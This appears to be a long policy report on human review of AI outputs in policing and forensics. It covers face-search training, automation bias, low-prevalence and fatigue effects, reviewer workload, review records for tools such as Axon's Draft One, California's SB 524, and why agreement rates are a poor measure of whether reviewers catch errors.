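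GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven US federal law enforcement agencies it examined had started using commercial and non-profit face search services without requiring any training. Six of them ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement. The FBI had told its privacy and ethics staff that certain users had to take training for one service, but in practice it only recommended the training. Of the 196 FBI staff who had used that service, 10 had completed it.

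Much of this has since changed. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. In June 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement began restricting accounts on Clearview AI, one of the services, to trained staff, with an annual check. Customs and Border Protection let its two services lapse and created a required course for anyone planning to use face recognition. GAO's only open recommendations concern privacy. It has closed all those on training, which confirms that the agencies adopted the requirements or controls it asked for, but doesn't show that trained staff catch more wrong candidates.

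### Knowing how the tool fails

A reviewer who knows the subject of a case well, such as road accidents, can still misread a tool's output. Angus Marshall, a digital forensics lecturer and expert witness, gave an example in ITPro's *Funding cuts lead to dodgy digital forensics*. Police were ready to charge a driver with using his phone just before a serious accident, because an automated report showed that many files on it had changed at the time of the collision. The officer mistook files labelled "plists" for playlists. They were property files, which had changed because the phone lost its Bluetooth connection when the car lost power.

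Face search tools with similar accuracy can differ in how often people catch their false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and collected pairs of faces that each had wrongly scored as a match. They showed the pairs to 801 untrained volunteers without any scores or labels. Based on the paper's sensitivity and criterion values, at the strictest setting volunteers accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 per cent from a third and 29 per cent from the fourth. An agency that chose between these products on accuracy alone could easily buy the one whose false matches its staff are least able to detect.

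Telling reviewers how accurate a tool is doesn't help much either. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told 94 people that the face matching software advising them was 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy. The software was the same throughout and was right about 93 per cent of the time. The stated figure made no significant difference to how well people did, and when the advice was wrong they did worse than people had done with no advice. Only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice, so the estimate for those pairs is rough.

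Even a correct accuracy figure doesn't show the reviewer which outputs are wrong. Training should therefore include examples of the tool's mistakes, such as lookalikes it wrongly ranked first or relevant files it failed to flag. A reviewer who has seen the tool confuse close relatives, for instance, has a reason to ask whether the candidate has a brother. Training should also cover what the labels in the tool's reports mean, which material it can't process, and what the latest update changed.

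### Losing skill to the tool

Reviewers can also lose skills they were trained in if the tool does the work that kept them in practice. Osborne, a researcher who uses AI tools daily, describes handing over more structuring, drafting and summarising than intended, and warns that a tool that works well enough may erode the expertise people need to review it without their noticing. Osborne offers personal experience and argument, but no measurements. The mechanism is plausible, and it is most worrying for new staff, who may never learn to do a task they have only reviewed.

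The risk of losing skill to automation probably varies with the task. Years of checking candidate lists had not made the passport officers better than students, so they had little skill from that work to lose. A DNA analyst who judges the number of contributors from a chart, or a detective who decides what matters in a long interview, has more. A laboratory could have each reviewer do a fixed share of the work unaided, perhaps one interview summary in ten, before opening the AI's version. It should also include some tasks with known answers, because reviewers who practice without feedback can keep making the same mistakes. *Error Rates* cites research in which feedback improved face matching.

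### Long sessions

People miss more as a monotonous task goes on, which psychologists call vigilance decline. In experiments modelled on passport control, participants became less accurate at matching faces during the session and more inclined to answer "same person". Tight time limits separately reduced accuracy. A reviewer near the end of a long queue may therefore accept a match they would have rejected earlier.

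Evidence from working fingerprint examiners is less direct. Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners over 1,444 difficult comparisons. Examiners who missed an identification that most others made had typically spent less time on the print and looked at fewer areas of it. They may have rushed, or they may have stopped early because the print looked hopeless.

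Decision fatigue is the theory that making decisions uses up a general mental resource, so that tired people fall back on the easiest answer. In *DFIR Backlogs, Burnout And Cognitive Fatigue*, Paul Gullon-Scott, a former digital forensic investigator at Northumbria Police, argues that overloaded examiners become less curious and rely more on automated outputs. He cites research on sentencing by tired judges. Psychologists dispute both the theory and the courtroom findings, and the article gives no error rates for forensic examiners. His description may still be accurate, as he spent nearly 30 years with the force.

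Without settling that dispute, an agency can distribute outputs randomly across the shift and compare the share of errors reviewers catch in the early and late hours. If the order isn't random, a fall in rejections might only mean that the easier cases came last.

### Rare errors

Even a rested reviewer tends to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have found it in airport staff looking for weapons in luggage and doctors looking for signs of disease. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25 per cent of the pairs showing two different people when such pairs made up half the total. When they made up a tenth, people missed nearly 50 per cent.

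A similar effect occurs in fingerprint comparison. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) gave 116 forensic science trainees and 108 untrained people 100 pairs of prints each. When half the pairs came from different people, participants wrongly called 45 per cent of those pairs a match. When only ten pairs came from different people, the figure rose to 70 per cent. The trainees were slightly better at telling prints apart overall, but the rarity of non-matching pairs affected them just as much.

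Participants could tell matches from non-matches about as well in both conditions, but their criterion for answering "match" fell from −0.24 to −0.90, meaning they needed less evidence to give that answer. They had learnt that "match" was usually right. Answering "match" more readily reduces the total number of mistakes, since participants also missed fewer true matches (13 per cent instead of 29 per cent). In forensic work, though, the extra false matches could lead police to the wrong person.

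Growns and colleagues report that earlier attempts to remove the effect by warning people, slowing them down or letting them correct their answers had largely failed. They tried having participants rate the similarity of five areas of each print before deciding. This didn't help either, although comparing faces feature by feature has improved accuracy.

The effect also sets in quickly. Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 10 per cent were mismatches, with and without answers from highly accurate software. Participants who saw only the software's verdict, "match" or "mismatch", already leaned strongly towards "match" in the first quarter of the test. Those who saw a similarity score leaned less, which is a reason to show a score rather than a verdict once the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. The software made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment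 doesn't show how many of its errors people would have caught.

Not every study finds that rare mismatches reduce accuracy. Kokje and colleagues gave 78 people AI advice on blocks of 40 pairs in which 50, 10 or 5 per cent were mismatches. Rarity produced a bias towards "match" but no significant change in accuracy. The test was weak because the 10 and 5 per cent blocks contained only four and two mismatches. Kokje and colleagues also point out that, unlike Papesh and Goldinger, they did not tell participants after each answer whether they were right. If the loss of accuracy depends on such feedback, it could be smaller in casework, where reviewers may learn the truth months later or never.

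Forensic examiners probably have this problem too. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs. But Growns and colleagues tested no practising examiners, and nobody knows the true proportion of matches in casework. *You shall not pass* suggests that experiments may understate the problem, because fewer than 1 per cent of passengers probably present a fake ID, a much lower proportion than in its own tests.

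Reviewers tend to err toward the answer they usually give. Those who mostly confirm a tool's correct matches will tend to accept a wrong one. Passport staff rarely see a genuine match, since by one estimate only about 1 application in 400 is fraudulent, so they will tend to overlook the rare list of possible matches that contains one. An agency should find out what its reviewers normally see before deciding which mistake to guard against. One remedy is to seed the work with errors so that reviewers see wrong outputs more often.

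### When a better tool lowers the catch rate

A more accurate tool makes wrong outputs rarer, but it may also make the remaining ones harder to spot. Papesh and Goldinger found that people caught 75 per cent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but only about 50 per cent when a tenth were. At those rates, people checking 1,000 pairs would miss 125 of 500 mismatches in the first case and about 50 of 100 in the second. Fewer mismatches get through in the second case, but an agency that still assumed a 75 per cent catch rate would expect only 25 misses, about half the true number.

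Every volunteer saw the same proportion of mismatched pairs, so Edakoth and colleagues could measure the effect of difficulty separately. They grouped the pairs by how strict the software's settings would have to be to exclude them. Volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches that only a loose setting would let through, and 21 per cent of those that would pass a much stricter one. The researchers write that detection fell by more than half, but by their own figures it fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent. The share of false matches accepted more than doubled.

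Stricter settings are still worth having. In a million comparisons of different people, software with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who performed like these volunteers would accept roughly 90 of them. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would produce 10, and they would accept about 2. These estimates are probably a little high for the volunteers' own conditions, since the researchers picked the most similar pairs in each group. But real surveillance images would be worse than the passport-style photographs in the test, and larger databases would contain closer lookalikes.

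An agency can't keep citing its old catch rate after a major software update or a change of threshold. The new software may be safer overall while the human check contributes less to that safety.

### Four hundred outputs in one shift

Skill and alertness make little difference if there isn't enough time. The number of outputs one person can check properly is:

minutes available ÷ minutes per check

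Suppose a reviewer has 400 outputs to review in a 480-minute shift, and a proper check takes four minutes. The reviewer can check 120 of them, which leaves 280 unchecked. If breaks, phone calls and urgent requests take 90 minutes, the number checked falls to 97.

Many reviewers would divide the time equally, giving each output 72 seconds. The log would then list 400 completed reviews, although none of them would be the full four-minute check. Accuracy would probably fall, by an amount that depends on the task. In a simulation where people used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions, they caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25.

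To compare the options, suppose also that 20 of the 400 outputs are wrong, a full check catches 80 per cent of errors, and a 72-second check catches 20 per cent.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs remaining, of 20 | What the agency can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried check of all 400 | 16 | A person looked briefly at every output |
| Full check of 120 chosen at random | about 15 | It checked 120 and did not review 280 |
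| Full check of the 120 riskiest, if they contain 12 of the errors | about 10 | It checked the riskiest 120 and did not review 280 |
| Enough staff to check all 400 | 4 | It checked every output |

Checking everything would take 1,600 minutes, or three and a third full shifts without breaks. A blind second review would double that. If the agency can't afford the staff, it can have the tool process less material, for example by searching only in the cases where a lead would matter most. Raising the tool's threshold until it flags 120 items is riskier, because the tool would then discard the other 280 too.

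Risk-based sampling only works if the ranking reflects both the chance of an error and the harm it could do. A tool's confidence score may be a poor measure of either.

If 280 outputs remain unreviewed, each should be labeled as unreviewed wherever it is sent, so that a prosecutor can ask for a check before relying on it. This is the cheapest option, but probably the least comfortable for an agency that has promised human review of every output.

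Figures on actual workloads are less solid. In *Battling Investigator Burnout in the Age of Infinite Digital Evidence*, Jared Barnhart, a former police detective who now works for the forensic tool vendor Cellebrite, says that investigators and forensic teams spend more than 20 hours per case reviewing digital evidence, and that many investigators handle six to ten cases at once. He doesn't explain where the numbers come from, and he recommends AI as part of the answer. If the numbers are right, six to ten cases require at least 120 to 200 hours of review, or three to five working weeks.

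### Backlogs, targets and the cost of saying no

Working conditions can put pressure on reviewers to accept an output even when nobody orders them to. Around 2019, the head of the Metropolitan Police's digital forensics unit told a House of Lords committee that the unit had a seven-month backlog and could not meet demand. Peter Sommer, an expert witness, told ITPro that most police units were working at more than 100 per cent of capacity and relied heavily on particular tools. Marshall described ordinary officers using automated kiosks to examine phones and then interpreting reports they often didn't understand. These are informed accounts of the conditions, but they don't measure how many errors the backlog caused.

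Volume targets can add to the pressure to accept outputs. Gullon-Scott argues that measuring examiners by volume rewards superficial work, and that performance measures should account for case complexity. He cites no trial of this, but a reviewer who approved all 400 outputs in a queue unread would score higher on volume than one who checked 120 of them properly.

Senior officers' expectations can have the same effect. According to ITPro, senior officials often propose AI as the solution to backlogs, and Osborne warns of managers who assume that a sophisticated tool must be reliable. If a force bought a tool on the promise that one person could handle 400 outputs a day, a reviewer who needs three and a third shifts for them would have to tell a senior officer that the promise was wrong. Some will, but others will find it easier to work faster.

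Software design can add to this pressure, for example if approval takes one click but rejection requires a written reason. Signal detection theory, as Mueller and colleagues apply it, predicts that people's criterion for choosing an answer depends on what they gain or lose by each answer, how common each answer is, and how hard the items are to tell apart. Their experiments did not vary the gains and losses, so the effect of such software on forensic reviewers is an inference from the theory.

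If only rejections require a written reason, and each reason takes six minutes, a reviewer who rejects 20 outputs needs 120 minutes to explain why. That is enough time for 30 more checks at four minutes each, so the reviewer who finds the most errors will appear the slowest. Requiring a one-minute note for every approval and rejection instead would remove this difference in time. The reviewer could check only 96 outputs in a shift instead of 120, but each approval would state what the reviewer had compared the output with.

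### What a manager can set

Accepting and rejecting an output should take equal effort, which is mostly a matter of software settings. The screen should open with no answer selected and make "cannot tell" as easy to choose as "yes" or "no". If a supervisor must agree to a rejection, the same supervisor should also review a sample of approvals, so that rejecting an output doesn't single the reviewer out. Any target should count only outputs that the reviewer checked against their source.

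Protected time means hours in which the reviewer has no other duties and nobody may interrupt except for an emergency. Gullon-Scott recommends it to help reviewers concentrate. It also helps the manager calculate workload accurately, because the time a check takes is easier to measure without interruptions. The manager should time real checks, including difficult ones, before deciding how many to assign per shift.

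Gullon-Scott also recommends rotating examiners between more and less intense cases. His work was mainly on child abuse, where the material is distressing, so rotation also gives examiners some relief from it. Rotation may limit the decline in vigilance by breaking up long sessions, but it is less likely to cure the low-prevalence effect, because a reviewer who moves to another queue in which nearly every output is correct will soon learn to expect correct outputs there too.

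Reviewers also need the right to stop when they are too tired to continue or when a batch reaches the agency's error limit. If the limit is fixed in advance, a junior reviewer doesn't have to argue with a detective who is waiting for a name. When a reviewer stops, the software should keep the outputs still in the queue marked "not reviewed". If a senior officer decides to use one anyway, that officer should record the decision under their own name.

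## Records that let others test the review

A defence lawyer or auditor usually examines a review months after it happened and has to work out from the file whether it could have caught a mistake. By then the reviewer may have changed jobs and will have handled hundreds of other outputs. A good review record lets a competent stranger reconstruct what the reviewer did, repeat it, and reach a different conclusion if the evidence supports one.

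### What the record should contain

The record should begin with the tool's name, version and settings, because a change to any of them can change the output. Axon's Draft One turns body-camera audio into a draft police report, and agencies can switch several of its safeguards on or off. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses a Mother Jones investigation into departments that had switched them off. If the record states only that an officer used Draft One, an outsider can't tell which safeguards were on that day.

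The next record to keep is the input, exactly as the tool received it. For a face search, this is the image file, which would have kept the Fargo detectives from wrongly assuming which picture West Fargo had submitted. For a language model, it is the full prompt. An officer who types "summarise the suspect's admissions" presupposes that there were some, and someone who reads only the summary won't know the request was worded that way.

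The agency also has to keep the unedited output, because it may be impossible to reproduce. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a face search repeated a year later will run on a database whose photographs have changed. For a face search, the agency has to keep the whole candidate list, including the people the reviewer rejected.

The record should show what the reviewer could see as well as what the tool produced. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that people in a newly created user role can read transcripts, and so can use Draft One, but by default cannot play the footage. They could check a draft only against the transcript, which software also produced. For a face search, the record should show whether the reviewer could see the scores and names and, if so, from what time.

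Most of the rest of the record covers the reviewer's own reasoning: the judgement made before seeing the AI's answer, the sources opened, any change of mind and the reason for it, and any disagreement with a colleague. The list of sources should include those that turned up nothing. Robert Dillon's lawyers say police left such sources out of the application for his arrest. Reasons should be specific. If a reviewer deletes a sentence the tool invented from a summary, the note should say "not in the recording" rather than "improved wording", so that the defence can learn of the error.

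The record should also state how long the review took, since that limits what the reviewer can have done. It should name the reviewer and include evidence of competence, preferably a recent test result on the same kind of task. It should note known limits, including any way the material falls outside what the laboratory has validated. It should also list what the agency disclosed to the other side, and when. In the Williams case, the application for charges did not mention that face search software had produced her name.

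### One review, two records

Suppose that a man used a stolen bank card at a petrol station, and that police searched their custody photographs with a still from the shop's camera. An examiner called Marsh reviewed the result. Both records below are invented, and they describe the same review. The first is a single line:

"AI result reviewed and confirmed. J. Marsh, 4 March 2026."

The second has an entry for each stage.

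| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image | Frame at 21.14 on 2 March, exported from the original video without editing (file 1); 61 pixels between the eyes |
| Search | Program version 4.2; custody database as of 3 March; 20 candidates requested; no minimum score |
| Output | Full list with ranks and scores, unedited (file 2); the same 20 photographs, shuffled and unnamed (file 3) |
| What Marsh could see | Files 1 and 3 only, until 10.50 |
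| Still alone, 10.05 to 10.20 | Nose and hairline usable; ears too dark; line on left cheek, scar or shadow |
| Comparison, 10.20 to 10.50 | Candidate K: similar nose and hairline; K has a mole by the right eyebrow, not visible in the still, which may be too blurred to show it. Possible match, low confidence. Sixteen others ruled out; three "cannot tell" |
| After seeing file 2, 10.50 to 10.55 | Program ranked K first. No change |
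| Second and third examiners, both blind | Both "cannot tell" on K; second examiner thinks the hairline too blurred to use |
| Sources | Opened: whole six-minute video; K's custody photograph from 2019. Not opened: till records; anything on where K was |
| Competence | Marsh: 34 of 40 face pairs correct, November 2025 |
| Known limits | Laboratory has validated the program only for images with at least 90 pixels between the eyes |
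| Result and disclosure | Inconclusive; K passed on as a lead only. All files and this record to the prosecutor on 5 March, for the defence |

Marsh may have honestly written "Confirmed" in the first record after looking at the top candidate and agreeing that he could be the man. But a detective or a court would take it to mean that K was the man, which none of the three examiners had concluded.

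Suppose police charge K and Marsh gives evidence. K's lawyer can establish from the single line who signed and when. With only that line, Marsh would have to rely on memory if asked how many other people the program suggested. The longer record gives the number and shows that Marsh could not rule out three of those people, so the defence can ask whether police looked into them.

The lawyer will also want to know whether Marsh had seen the program's first choice before comparing the faces. Marsh could truthfully say no with either record, but only the longer one gives a time that the colleague who hid the ranking could confirm. The longer record also shows that Marsh noted the mole, which counted against the match, before anyone had charged K, so nobody can suggest that it came up only under questioning.

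The most awkward question for the prosecution is about image quality. The still has 61 pixels between the eyes, well below the 90 for which the laboratory has tested the program, so nobody knows how much weight to give the program's ranking of K first. If the defence had only the first record, it would probably never learn this, because it would have no reason to ask for the validation report and no measurement to compare with it.

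A defence expert could repeat the work by running file 1 through the same version of the program and comparing the new list with file 2, or by comparing the faces afresh. The second test is more useful, but only if the expert hasn't already read Marsh's conclusion. The agency should therefore put the images and the conclusions in separate files, so that the expert can look at the images first.

Neither record shows where K was on the evening of 2 March, why the program ranked him first, or how carefully Marsh looked during the half-hour of comparison. The longer record is also mostly Marsh's own account. It is still much fairer to Marsh, because an examiner who did everything properly but wrote only one line would look the same in court as one who had done nothing.

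### The dispute over Draft One

The best-known argument about review records concerns Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published an investigation of it based on public records and Axon's own manuals. An officer generated a draft, edited it, signed a statement that they had reviewed it, and pasted the text into the department's reporting system. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs showed that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but no record showed which sentences the software had written.

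Axon chose not to store the original draft. At a round-table discussion, one of its product managers said this was because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices.

In an example from EFF, a report states that a suspect agreed with an accusation. The software may have misread a "yeah", which people often say just to show that they are listening, or the officer may have added the sentence. Without the AI draft, the officer's recollection is the only evidence of which happened. EFF also warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say that the AI wrote the contradictory part, and nobody could easily disprove it.

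Some departments could not find their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One".

Axon's reply appears in full in Belanger (2025), *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The company said that officers remain fully responsible for every report and that an unalterable audit trail records each use of Draft One. It had also recently begun letting agencies export usage reports for each officer, which answers part of EFF's complaint. It argued that Draft One mirrors how police have always written reports, with only the final, approved version saved and open to disclosure.

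The disagreement between EFF and Axon is about whether an AI draft is more like an officer's own rough copy or someone else's document. EFF has the stronger argument. When an officer deletes a sentence from their own rough copy, both versions came from a person who was there and can answer questions about it. The first version of an AI draft came from software that cannot testify, and the officer's changes to it are the best available evidence of whether the officer reviewed it. Axon is right that the officer is responsible for the final text either way, but a court also needs to know what the officer checked.

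A supervisor cannot make up for a missing record by reading closely. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a study by Ian Adams and colleagues in which 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but they did no better than chance at identifying which reports involved AI.

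Saved drafts would also help agencies learn how the tool fails. In Heber City, Utah, report-writing software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, according to SmarterArticles. Any reader would delete that, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might have added a plausible threat. An agency that kept its drafts could search them for other lines that nobody at the scene had spoken.

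### What California's law requires

California has since made departments keep the first draft. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 524*), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026, *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*). A report written wholly or partly with AI must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI helped to write it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

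The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report. The first draft is defined as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and the audit trail must identify at least who used the AI and which footage went into it. Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement. A lawyer who finds a difference between the draft and the report can therefore ask why the officer made the change, but presumably can't present the draft as the officer's earlier account.

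When the law passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One kept no log of who had written what. To comply, departments would need Axon to change the product, or officers would have to save evidence of the drafts themselves. Otherwise, departments would have to stop using it. Axon responded with a setting that retains original drafts, planned for December 2025. According to Axon's March 2026 guide, the setting is off by default, so California departments have to switch it on. Axon's stated reason is that the software shouldn't start storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies.

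A second setting deletes each draft when the retention period for its footage ends. If a department keeps reports longer than footage, it could break the law by accident, because the draft will be deleted while the law still requires it to be kept. The guide warns agencies with such policies to leave this setting off.

Even with the right settings, the saved draft doesn't show which details the officer supplied. Before generating a draft, an officer can add details by speaking or typing, and Draft One works them into the narrative. The audit trail shows that the officer added something, but Axon doesn't store the words. SmarterArticles illustrates how much a small change can matter with a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband in one version and "into" it in another. According to EFF's 2025 account, Draft One works from sound and does not process the video, so it could not have drawn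 on footage of the movement. If "into" appears only in the final report, the officer added it. If it is already in the saved draft, somebody may have said it on the recording, the officer may have added it beforehand, or the software may have made it up. An outsider can check the recording, but if the word isn't there, they cannot tell whether it came from the officer or the software.

SB 524 doesn't require agencies to keep that added input, the program's version and settings, or the reasons for an officer's edits. Its definition covers systems that draft report narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so the bill sets no record-keeping rule for a California detective who reviews a face search or a classifier's selection of files. It also sets no penalty for losing a draft.

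KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) quotes Brian Marvel, president of the police organisation PORAC, who objected that an earlier, broader version of the law would have made agencies keep every AI-generated draft, interim version and final version, each with its own label. He said this would burden short-staffed forces and create broad liability, and he welcomed the narrower law. The compromise loses little, because a lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report and find every lasting change the officer made, though not the reason for it. Fresno's police already used Draft One, and their spokesperson did not expect the new rules to be especially burdensome.

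Few other places require as much. Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice* reports that Utah was the only state to require disclosure before California did. Wyoming, where several departments are testing report-writing software, has no specific law requiring disclosure or retention, according to SmarterArticles. Felix and colleagues say the broader AI laws in Texas and Colorado deal mainly with prohibited or high-risk uses, notice to the public and appeals. In King County, Washington, prosecutors told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI.

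### What forensic standards already require

Forensic laboratories have had stricter rules for years. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, doesn't mention AI, but it requires technical records with enough information to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. Staff must record observations when they make them, and the records must identify who did the work and who checked it. If someone amends a record, the laboratory must keep both versions and record who made the change and when.

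These rules cover much of the list above when applied to an AI output. Nobody can repeat a face search without the image and the program's version and settings. A first judgement is an observation, so the examiner must write it down at the time and must not overwrite it after a later change of mind. A laboratory that kept only an examiner's edited version of an AI draft would struggle to show that it had met the rule on amendments.

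The Forensic Science Regulator's code for England and Wales builds on the same standard and requires accreditation to it for many laboratory activities. The code includes a critical finding check, in which a second practitioner may work blind. A record of what that practitioner knew, and when, is especially important because without it nobody can tell afterwards whether the check was blind. SWGDE's general guidance on digital evidence also calls for notes that would let another competent examiner repeat the findings independently.

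These rules have two weaknesses. First, they govern forensic units and examiners, but a detective who compares two photographs at a desk, or a patrol officer who edits a draft report, often works outside any laboratory's quality system. The Williams, Choudhury and Lipps cases went wrong in these settings. Second, the rules predate the current tools. They don't require an examiner to note whether the AI's answer was on screen, so a laboratory could pass a strict audit without ever recording this. Osborne argues that existing quality management is a useful foundation, but that laboratories must adapt it to model updates, automation bias and the possibility that human review becomes less meaningful over time.

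According to Osborne, *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Forensic Science* (2025), by Stacey, Fleming and colleagues, gives organisations a practical way to document a proposed AI project, think through its risks and benefits, and decide on safeguards before operational use. This paperwork would help a defence expert who wanted to know why a laboratory chose a tool and which failures it expected, but it can't replace notes on what an examiner did in a particular case. The two records should refer to each other, so that a limit identified during planning, such as a minimum image quality, appears in the record of every case it affects.

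### How records mislead

A detailed record can mislead if the reviewer wrote it too late. Suppose Marsh had made no notes until the week before the trial. By then Marsh would know that police had charged K, and might honestly remember the "line on left cheek, scar or shadow" as a scar. Without a date, a reader could not tell these notes from ones written on 4 March. Late notes are better than none, but they should show when the reviewer wrote them.

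Throwing away notes after writing them up can do similar damage. The West Midlands officer turned his handwritten notes of the call with Dutch commanders into an email, then threw the notes away. Cooke read the email, but it did not settle what the Dutch had said, because nobody had recorded the call and the documents and interviewees' accounts differed.

The force's report included a disputed figure of 5,000 Dutch police officers. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers on the call, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. If they are right, somebody applied the Paris figure to Amsterdam, and the original handwritten notes might have shown whether the officer misheard it or somebody changed it later. That conversation didn't involve AI, but an officer who keeps only the edited version of an AI draft destroys the same kind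 of evidence.

Identical wording is another warning sign. In Draft One's default acknowledgement, the officer declares that they "reviewed the report in detail" and types their name below. The wording is the same whether the officer spent twenty minutes with the footage or none, so it makes clear who is responsible, but an auditor can't use it to tell which reports anyone checked. According to the guide, users can also copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the software asks for the acknowledgement, so part of a draft can enter a report without one.

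Most logs record clicks, though they look more objective because software makes them. Draft One's entries include the user's name, the footage selected, the type of incident and whether the officer added narration. A separate activity log can show that an officer accessed a piece of evidence. Neither log shows that the officer compared the draft with the evidence. EFF obtained sample logs and learned little from them about how officers had used the tool.

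An auditor can use short times in a log to find nominal reviews, but shouldn't treat long times as evidence of active review. If a reviewer opened a list of twenty faces at 09.14.02 and approved the first at 09.14.09, there was no proper comparison. If the approval came forty minutes later, the reviewer may have studied every face or been away from the desk.

Some agencies try to get better evidence of review by setting the software to require edits. Draft One can block the release of a draft until the officer has changed a set share of the words, from 10 to 40 per cent. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement by reordering sentences without checking them. An officer who receives an accurate draft still has to alter it. The log would show heavy editing in both cases.

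Another setting inserts absurd sentences that the officer must find and delete, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Deleting the sentence shows that the officer looked at that part of the page, but not that they would have noticed a wrong street name, which they could find only by checking the recording. Controls can also fail. According to EFF, Axon told one police department that a bug had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

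### What detail costs

Good records take time that reviewers could spend on checking. Suppose the longer record of Marsh's review takes 12 minutes to write and the single line takes one minute. A unit that reviews 30 face searches a week would spend an extra five and a half hours writing. If software filled in the image details, version, settings, candidate list and times, and the reviewer wrote only the judgements and reasons, the record might take 5 minutes, and the extra writing time would fall to two hours a week.

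Storage is a much smaller problem. Draft One's longest standard option is 600 to 800 words, or about 5 kilobytes of plain text, so a department that produced 100,000 drafts of that length a year would need about half a gigabyte. The main expense is finding the drafts, removing private details, handing them over, and perhaps explaining in court why the final report differs. Axon's product manager was right that saved drafts create work for prosecutors, but much of that work is answering questions that a defendant is entitled to ask.

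A more serious objection is that reviewers can come to fill in the paperwork by rote. If a form has a box marked "differences considered", many of the entries may read "none significant" within a month. The form would then make a nominal review look more convincing than the single line did. EFF argues for saving drafts on grounds of accountability, and offers no evidence that officers check more carefully when they know the software will keep the draft.

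Review forms can limit this by asking for entries that someone else could show to be wrong. "Reviewed against footage" is almost impossible to disprove, whereas "Witness mentions contact lenses at 08.15" takes a minute to check, and a reviewer who never opened the recording would have to guess it. A form with four such specific entries is more useful than one with thirty boxes to tick, provided that a supervisor sometimes checks the entries against the recording.

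Disclosure can also make examiners less candid. If Marsh expects a barrister to read out every recorded doubt, Marsh may record fewer. An agency can't remove that pressure, but it can avoid adding to it by never holding a recorded doubt against the examiner. Supervisors should worry more about an examiner who has compared hundreds of blurred stills and never written "cannot tell" than about one who records doubts.

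The amount of detail in the record should depend on how the output will be used. If the output only sets the order of work, an automatic log of the tool, input and output, labelled "not reviewed", is enough. If someone will use the output to arrest, charge or clear a person, the reviewer should write the full record before passing the result on, so that the record can still affect what happens next. Marsh's note that the image fell below the validated quality would help K's lawyer at trial, but it would be far more useful to a detective who had not yet applied for a warrant.

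## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

To measure how often its reviewers notice wrong outputs, an agency has to give them outputs it knows are wrong and count how many they reject. A review record can show how an examiner reached one decision, but not how often reviewers would notice an error. Review software usually reports the share of outputs that reviewers approved, which is easier to get but is very weak evidence of whether they are catching errors.

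### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B rejects 15 of the 20 wrong outputs and 10 of the 980 correct ones. Reviewer C checks nothing and rejects 25 outputs at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 100 per cent | 97.5 per cent | 97.5 per cent |
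| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 0 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 980 | 0 | 10 | 24.5 |
| Catch rate | 0 | 75 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| False rejection rate | 0 | 1.0 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Results right after review | 98 per cent | 98.5 per cent | 95.6 per cent |

B's catch rate is 15 ÷ 20, and its false rejection rate is 10 ÷ 980. Judged by agreement, A is the best of the three and B is no better than C. The share of results that are right after review is a fairer measure, but it puts B only slightly ahead of A, at 98.5 per cent to 98, because most of the outputs were correct to begin with. A manager could easily conclude from these figures that the choice of reviewer hardly matters, although A lets 20 errors through and B lets through 5.

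The override rate is 100 per cent minus the agreement rate, so it is 2.5 per cent for both B and C. It can at least put an upper limit on the catch rate. If validation has shown that about 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and reviewers override only 2 in 1,000, they can't be catching more than a tenth of the errors. A high override rate is harder to interpret, and so is a change in the rate. A fall might mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped challenging its outputs.

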